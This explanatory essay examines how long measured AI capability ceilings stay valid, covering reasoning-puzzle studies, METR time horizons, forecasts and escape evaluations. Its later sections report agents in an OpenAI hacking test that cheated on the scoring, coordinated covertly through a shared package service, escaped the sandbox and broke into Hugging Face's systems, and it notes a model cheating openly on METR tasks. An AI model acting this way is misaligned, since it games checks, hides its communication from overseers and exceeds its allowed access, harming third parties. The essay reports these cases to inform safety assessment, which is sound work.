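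In June 2025, Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, models did well with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely, according to a later summary in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025).

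Shojaee and colleagues described this as a fundamental limit. They found that models did not develop problem-solving abilities that carried over to harder planning tasks. They also found that models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

A sudden collapse is less surprising than it looks, because the number of moves grows quickly. The table shows how often a model with a constant error rate would finish the puzzle.

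| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If accuracy stays at 99% per move, three more disks cut the success rate from 73% to 8%. A graph of success against the number of disks would show a collapse, which readers could easily mistake for a point where reasoning breaks down. The constant error rate doesn't explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles, so something else was probably happening too.

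Critics objected to the set-up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them was not evidence of a limit. This objection does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi results. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models struggled with having to list every move. In its preliminary tests, several models were asked for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested.

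A model may have seen this program many times in training, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. But a safety argument doesn't need to settle what counts as reasoning, because an agent with a command line could complete the 32,767 moves by writing the program and running it. Shojaee and colleagues measured a limit on models working without tools.

The *Comment* also argues more generally that the number of steps in a solution doesn't determine how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing the next move, so a long solution is tedious but not especially difficult. Other puzzles have short solutions that are hard to find. A model might therefore make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail a planning problem with a much shorter solution. If so, no single number N can describe how far a model can plan.

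One of the original results supports this reading. Shojaee and colleagues report that models did no better when given an explicit algorithm. If the models had failed because they couldn't plan, the algorithm should have helped, because it supplies the plan. That it didn't help suggests the models had trouble carrying out the plan accurately.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a single model working straight through would have essentially no chance of finishing.

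Their system split the task so that each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt. Each call started with a short prompt instead of a record of hundreds of thousands of earlier moves.

The software then held a vote on every move. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the right answer wins is

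1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ),

where p is the accuracy of one try and k is the required lead. With 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the system would have about a 34% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A lead of four would raise this to about 99%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks don't cost much more per move than shorter ones.

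Meyerson and colleagues also took steps to reduce shared errors. They noticed that when its reasoning went wrong, the model tended to write long or badly formatted answers, so the software discarded these and ran the model again. In an early check, they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had given the same wrong answer more often than the right one on any of those moves, extra votes would have confirmed the mistake and the run would have failed.

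The result refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out more than a few hundred dependent steps. It doesn't contradict the measurements by Shojaee and colleagues, who tested a model writing out the whole solution by itself. The ceiling failed when people applied a result about the bare model to any system built on it. The same confusion made GPT-4 Turbo look unable to exploit software flaws.

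It is much weaker evidence about planning. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the model only had to follow instructions. They chose this design to separate execution from what they call insight. They report that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one, but the puzzle is famous. In early experiments, a version of the system that divided up the work by itself gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that takes much less planning than an attack on a company's network.

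The puzzle also has features that most real tasks lack. Its full state fits in a short prompt, every move has a predictable result, and nothing changes while the software collects votes. An agent working inside an unfamiliar computer system has to guess at much of what it can't see. Copies of the agent that lack the same information are likely to make the same wrong guess, and voting wouldn't correct it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps. But the puzzle was also stricter than most real work, because a single wrong move counted as failure.

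Meyerson and colleagues think that splitting up tasks could make AI safer, since each call sees only a small part of the job and small models can do most of the work. But splitting up tasks could also undermine a capability ceiling. A developer might test a small model, find that it loses track after 100 steps, and conclude that it can't carry out a long plan. Someone else could then supply the plan and use thousands of calls to the same model to carry it out. A competent person who wants to misuse the model may need it only to execute the plan. The claim that a model can't carry out long plans is easier to defend when the model acts alone, because it would also have to come up with the plan and work out how to divide it.

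### Limits on every computer

Some claimed limits would apply to any computer, not just to transformers, because the task itself seems too hard. In one of the puzzles from the Apple study, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Finding the shortest solution is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But it is easy to find a solution that is nearly as short, as the table in the *Comment* shows. A model with a harmful goal would rarely need the best possible plan, so this type of hardness does little to stop it.

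Hard problems are much more useful in cryptography. A developer might argue that a model can't forge the digital signature that the developer's servers require before they install new software. This capability ceiling would also apply to far more capable models, as long as forging the signature really is hard. For nearly all schemes in use, nobody has proved that it is, so cryptographers rely on assumptions that have survived many attempts to break them.

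Two events in 2026 showed how such assumptions can fail. One was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Many other results about hard problems assumed it.

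In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a method for solving 3-SAT in subexponential time, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input, and the paper comes with a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

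The refutation doesn't break any cipher in use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best theoretical running time does better than trying every possibility only for problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, vastly more than any computer could store. The hypothesis was also about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, whereas a cipher needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. The refutation did remove the support for theoretical results that had assumed the hypothesis. The limit on a single pass through a transformer depends on different conjectures, which the refutation doesn't disprove but which are also unproved.

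The attack on HAWK had greater practical consequences. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk.

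An attack that halves the effective length of a key would reduce the work of breaking a 128-bit key from about 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage. A 256-bit key would still require about 2¹²⁸. A developer whose safety argument depends on cryptography can therefore gain a safety margin by using longer keys, at least against attacks of this kind. It can also choose schemes that experts have studied for decades. HAWK had passed two years of review, but this was evidence only that those reviewers did not find an attack with the methods they had.

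## How long does a ceiling stay valid after it is measured?

A model can exceed its measured ceiling even if its weights don't change, because people keep finding better scaffolds and prompts after the test. Within months the developer usually releases a stronger model, which the old safety argument doesn't cover.

A stronger model also changes what people can do with AI help, which matters for claims about misuse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

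To estimate how long a ceiling will last, a developer needs to track ability over time. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled contractors to do the task and averages their successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

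P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the same curve to calculate the horizon at 80% success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.8, and on the same curve the model has about a 16% chance of completing a task that takes a person 20 hours. A horizon under three hours therefore doesn't show that the model can't do 20-hour tasks.

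The 16% may be an average over tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than a one-in-six chance of success on each task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous 20-hour task would need to know whether it resembles the tasks the model can do.

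METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing tasks and attempts at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval, which for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The interval is wide because there are few tasks at any given length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which mattered most in 2025.

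A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026) reports horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A developer can't use the software figure as a ceiling on laboratory work, or vice versa.

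### METR's six-month projection

METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and considered the model below the dangerous level by a reasonable margin. One danger it assessed was that AI would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise set off a very rapid increase in AI ability. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems get and keep the resources to run independently of people.

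In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It used resampling to get ranges of plausible growth rates and starting horizons for those models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally able model in internal use 60 days before the release. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the horizon it had just measured.

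METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that either danger would require a horizon longer than 20 hours. It did not say how much longer, so readers can't work out the margin.

METR explained why 20 hours seemed safe. A model at that level would still fail half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a simple video game by playing it. Agents also tended to do worse in messy real situations than on tests. For example, some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR also argued that people who check all AI-written code in detail can't work ten times as fast, because checking it often takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, which is a good argument as long as people keep checking.

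The table compares the projection with later measurements.

| | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| METR's worst case for OpenAI models, April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

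These results don't refute the projection, because both later models came from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 still had the longest measured horizon on 20 March 2026, so no OpenAI model that METR had measured by then was above the worst case. But as a limit for the whole industry, 13 hours 25 minutes would have left almost no margin by February and probably none by May. The intervals for both Anthropic models also extend well past 20 hours, so METR's data couldn't show that either model was still below the level METR had called safe.

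METR had made its conclusion conditional on the trend holding. It warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### When the test runs out of long tasks

The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", mostly reflects the limits of the test. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solves most of them, the results might fit a time horizon of 30 hours about as well as one of 100. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

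The November report showed signs of this problem. To check how long a horizon its tests could measure, METR calculated the score of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. That agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours after METR removed tasks that seemed faulty. METR correctly concluded that its tests still had room for higher scores, but the 20-hour level was above the range it had shown it could measure.

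METR added longer tasks in January 2026 but acknowledged that the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). This shortage made the choice of statistical method matter more. The table gives METR's estimates of how different choices would change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 or models of similar ability.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
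|---|---|
| Using a different reasonable curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Choosing a different mix of tasks | often up to half or double |

A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can only allow for those failures by making the whole curve flatter. A flatter curve also predicts more success on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon, so removing the easy failures made the curve steeper and lowered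 the horizon.

Most of these changes lower the estimate, which is somewhat reassuring for a ceiling, but not all do. METR's published task lengths ignore people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took those failures into account, model horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So a developer can estimate the recent speed of progress fairly well, but has a much poorer idea of how far a model is from a dangerous level.

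Some doublings of an AI's time horizon may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated openly. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

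METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If so, models passed the 20-hour mark within a year of the Codex-Max report.

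Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The tenfold speed-up that worried METR doesn't seem to have happened. METR estimated that scores on AECI, a benchmark measure used by Anthropic, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes's *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Faster benchmark progress is also not the same as faster researchers. Still, the estimate suggests METR was right that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for a tenfold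 speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Setting an expiry date

If horizons grow at a steady rate, the time until a model reaches a dangerous level is

doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / measured level).

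The next table applies this to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using 20 hours as the dangerous level for illustration. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and possibly less since 2024. In METR's more recent trend, the doubling time was about four months. The two-month column roughly matches the pace between Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. That pace may be partly noise.

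| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (best estimate) | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (top of the interval) | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The ceiling might last from four months to nearly two years, depending on which plausible numbers the developer uses. If the developer was already using an equally able model internally two months before the release, each figure falls by two months. Doubling the margin extends the ceiling's life by only one doubling time.

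The simplest rule is to treat a ceiling as valid for a fixed period. METR's outlook covered six months, and the illustrative claim by Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of better scaffolding and prompting. Outsiders can easily check whether a date has passed. But a fixed period doesn't adjust when progress speeds up. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, six months' worth would arrive in a little over three months.

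Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level. The gap has to be large enough to cover how much a model could improve before the company responds. Suppose the company tests every three months and ability doubles every four months. A model just under the alert threshold could improve by a factor of 1.7 before the next test. If new safeguards then take three months to build, the factor rises to 2.8. If tests might also show only half of a model's true ability, the threshold has to be 5.7 times below the dangerous level. If ability doubles every two months instead, it has to be 16 times below. A threshold two or three times below the dangerous level would be adequate only if progress were slow and the tests were accurate.

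A third rule is to test again whenever training compute has grown by a certain multiple. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy set the multiple at four, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for six. Both used "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing. Both companies also set a time limit to cover improvements made after training, which was six months at Anthropic and three at DeepMind.

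A rule that requires retesting based only on training compute is much weaker. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure as its threshold for coverage. A developer that retested only when a model passed 10²⁶ operations would have missed several of the year's important models.

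In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all of them, so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The amount of computing power used could therefore still identify the very largest training runs, but it can't show that a model below the threshold is weak.

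Effective compute avoids this problem in principle. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a model trained with the same raw compute as its predecessor has four times the effective compute and needs a new test. But someone has to estimate how much the new algorithms improve efficiency, usually from how well the resulting models perform, so the rule still depends on measuring ability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to do tasks. Each company would commit not to train a model below a certain loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a measure of raw computing misses. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after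 pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not show that later training had made a model much better at long tasks.

Only repeated testing of a deployed model can detect that people have found better ways to use the same weights, but this testing is slow and expensive. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and as of May 2026 it had published no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. That should shorten the delay, although the evaluators will still need tests that the models can fail.

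These rules work best together. A developer could set its argument to expire on a fixed date, or sooner if a model passes the alert threshold, effective compute grows by the chosen multiple, or a new scaffold raises the deployed model's score.

### How good have the forecasts been?

A ceiling's expiry date is a forecast, and some forecasts have set ceilings far too low. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. They typically expected this in 2030 or later. Further testing showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. A developer that planned its safeguards around those dates would have had them ready about five years late.

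Forecasts of time horizons have also been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. The following month, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents were no longer likely to struggle with 24-hour tasks by December, and raised the estimate to over 100 hours. If the best models' 50% horizon is now about a working week, the first forecast was too low and the second may be too high.

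Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached just over 2 hours. According to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the scenario *AI 2027* included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 30 minutes in November.

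Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts still greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may come from the data. For example, no model could reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks that staff gave to AI were impossible. But the gap is so large that it probably also reflects difficulty with messy work.

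Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do all of a researcher's job. They are less useful for setting a ceiling, because a model that fails most messy tasks might still succeed at a dangerous task that is well specified and easy to check. Progress has been fastest on that kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train models on them. A ceiling on finding software flaws should therefore expire sooner than one on running a research programme.

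Developers should set expiry dates from the fast end of the range, as METR did, rather than from the most likely outcome, because setting a ceiling too low is the more dangerous error.

Even extrapolating from the fast end of a trend would not account for a change in how agents handle long work. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long project into smaller pieces, often for different people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and the team could keep going almost indefinitely. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But it might work for many software projects, and a ceiling on long plans could then disappear within one or two doublings.

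## How have ceilings on escape and self-copying fared?

Since 2023, evaluators have tested whether AI agents could leave the computers they run on, copy their weights to other computers and keep themselves running there. These are three separate ceilings, though writing about "escape" often merges them. An agent can break out of a test environment without taking its weights. If it did copy its weights to an outside computer, it would still need enough hardware to run on and a way to pay for or steal it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded the first ceiling in a real incident, but they did not show that a model can steal its own weights or keep itself running independently for long.

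### From the 2023 tests to RepliBench

ARC Evals, now called METR, ran the first well-known tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. These results were fair evidence of a ceiling for those four agents. Kinniment and colleagues did not extend that ceiling to the next generation of models, and they expected that fine-tuning could make even the existing models much better agents.

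AISI's later *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-copying into 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a server, setting up a copy on a new computer and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each family, the number fell to nine.

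The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and get weights out of servers with simple defences. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The ceiling therefore depended on only a few missing skills. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but might soon if they improved in these areas or had human help.

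AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. AISI still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because the tests were simpler than real conditions. The report also found that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

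### Escape tests in spring 2026

Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a test with 18 ways of breaking out of one common kind of sandbox. AISI put each test sandbox inside a second, stronger one, so an agent that escaped the first could not reach real systems.

The leading models reliably escaped from sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes, and sometimes escaped when they had to combine several flaws. None solved the hardest cases, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Every escape used a flaw that was already public.

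These results gave weak support for a ceiling under which models escape from badly configured sandboxes but don't find new flaws in good ones. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and success was still rising with the number of tokens. One model also found an escape route that the designers had not intended, so evaluators may not be able to list all the routes in advance.

Two months later, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill on 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. The agent gets a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn that input into a working attack that gives it access it shouldn't have. The table shows the results with a two-hour limit and the standard defences switched off.

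| Model | Working attacks (of 898) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |

Turning on the defences lowered the success rates substantially but not to zero. Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its runs averaged only 14 minutes, compared with 67, so it may have been giving up or refusing.

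The score of 157 out of 898 includes only attacks that used the intended flaw, because Wang and colleagues wanted to measure that particular skill. An agent trying to get out of a sandbox can use whichever flaw is easiest, so the score may be too low to serve as a ceiling on escape.

The two-hour limit also lowered the score. In its own tests, with many attempts and some very large token budgets, OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had answered correctly. Models had therefore answered the other 700, or 78%, correctly at least once, although some of those answers may have come from cheating.

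### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's internal network.

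This set-up was safe only if the agents could not reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately, but they all shared that service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the package service as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

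Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could turn the flaw they were given into an attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Agents soon found a general way to produce the right answers, but mistakenly believed the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. They then worked together on ways to fool it.

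From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its live systems, using accidentally published login details and other previously unknown flaws. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of the system to administrator-level access across several. About 700 agents took part. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

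None of this required an agent with the goal of being free. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped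 all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that any single control is fully reliable. It now plans for models that may find new flaws and attack the controls. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and probing its environment. OpenAI is adding several independent barriers around its tests, monitoring the models' reasoning more closely and changing its alignment training.

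The message board matters for how evaluators estimate small chances of success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculated for an earlier test that an agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs far fewer tries than one that starts again. At OpenAI, each agent's discoveries stayed on the board after its run ended. One agent posted 14 sets of login details for others to use. On 19 July, a different research model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Tests that run each agent alone, from a clean start, can't measure how much agents gain from earlier agents' discoveries.

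The chance of an escape also depends on the number of runs. If an agent escaped on its own in only one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 independent runs would be about 86%. An agent that escaped could then show the others how.

### Had anyone justified the ceiling?

OpenAI says its earlier controls balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It should have revised that understanding before July, because agents had already broken through the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these earlier incidents, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

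| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through it | A team noticed some of this activity around that time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
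| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |

By 7 July, OpenAI's agents had already got out of the same kind of environment, in one case while working on the same test. This was better evidence of their ability to escape than any benchmark could provide. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, so the isolation now depended on the agents not finding another, and they found one within about two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

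Outsiders also had evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found several unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI had also described a model that tried to get into the test's own infrastructure after it was accidentally given an impossible hacking task.

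Epoch AI published this the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easy to pick out the evidence that had pointed the right way. It concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. But the evidence it cites is older than the incident, and OpenAI had ready access to it because two of the company's researchers co-wrote ExploitGym. The results also cover both skills the agents needed, which were finding new flaws and turning them into working attacks.

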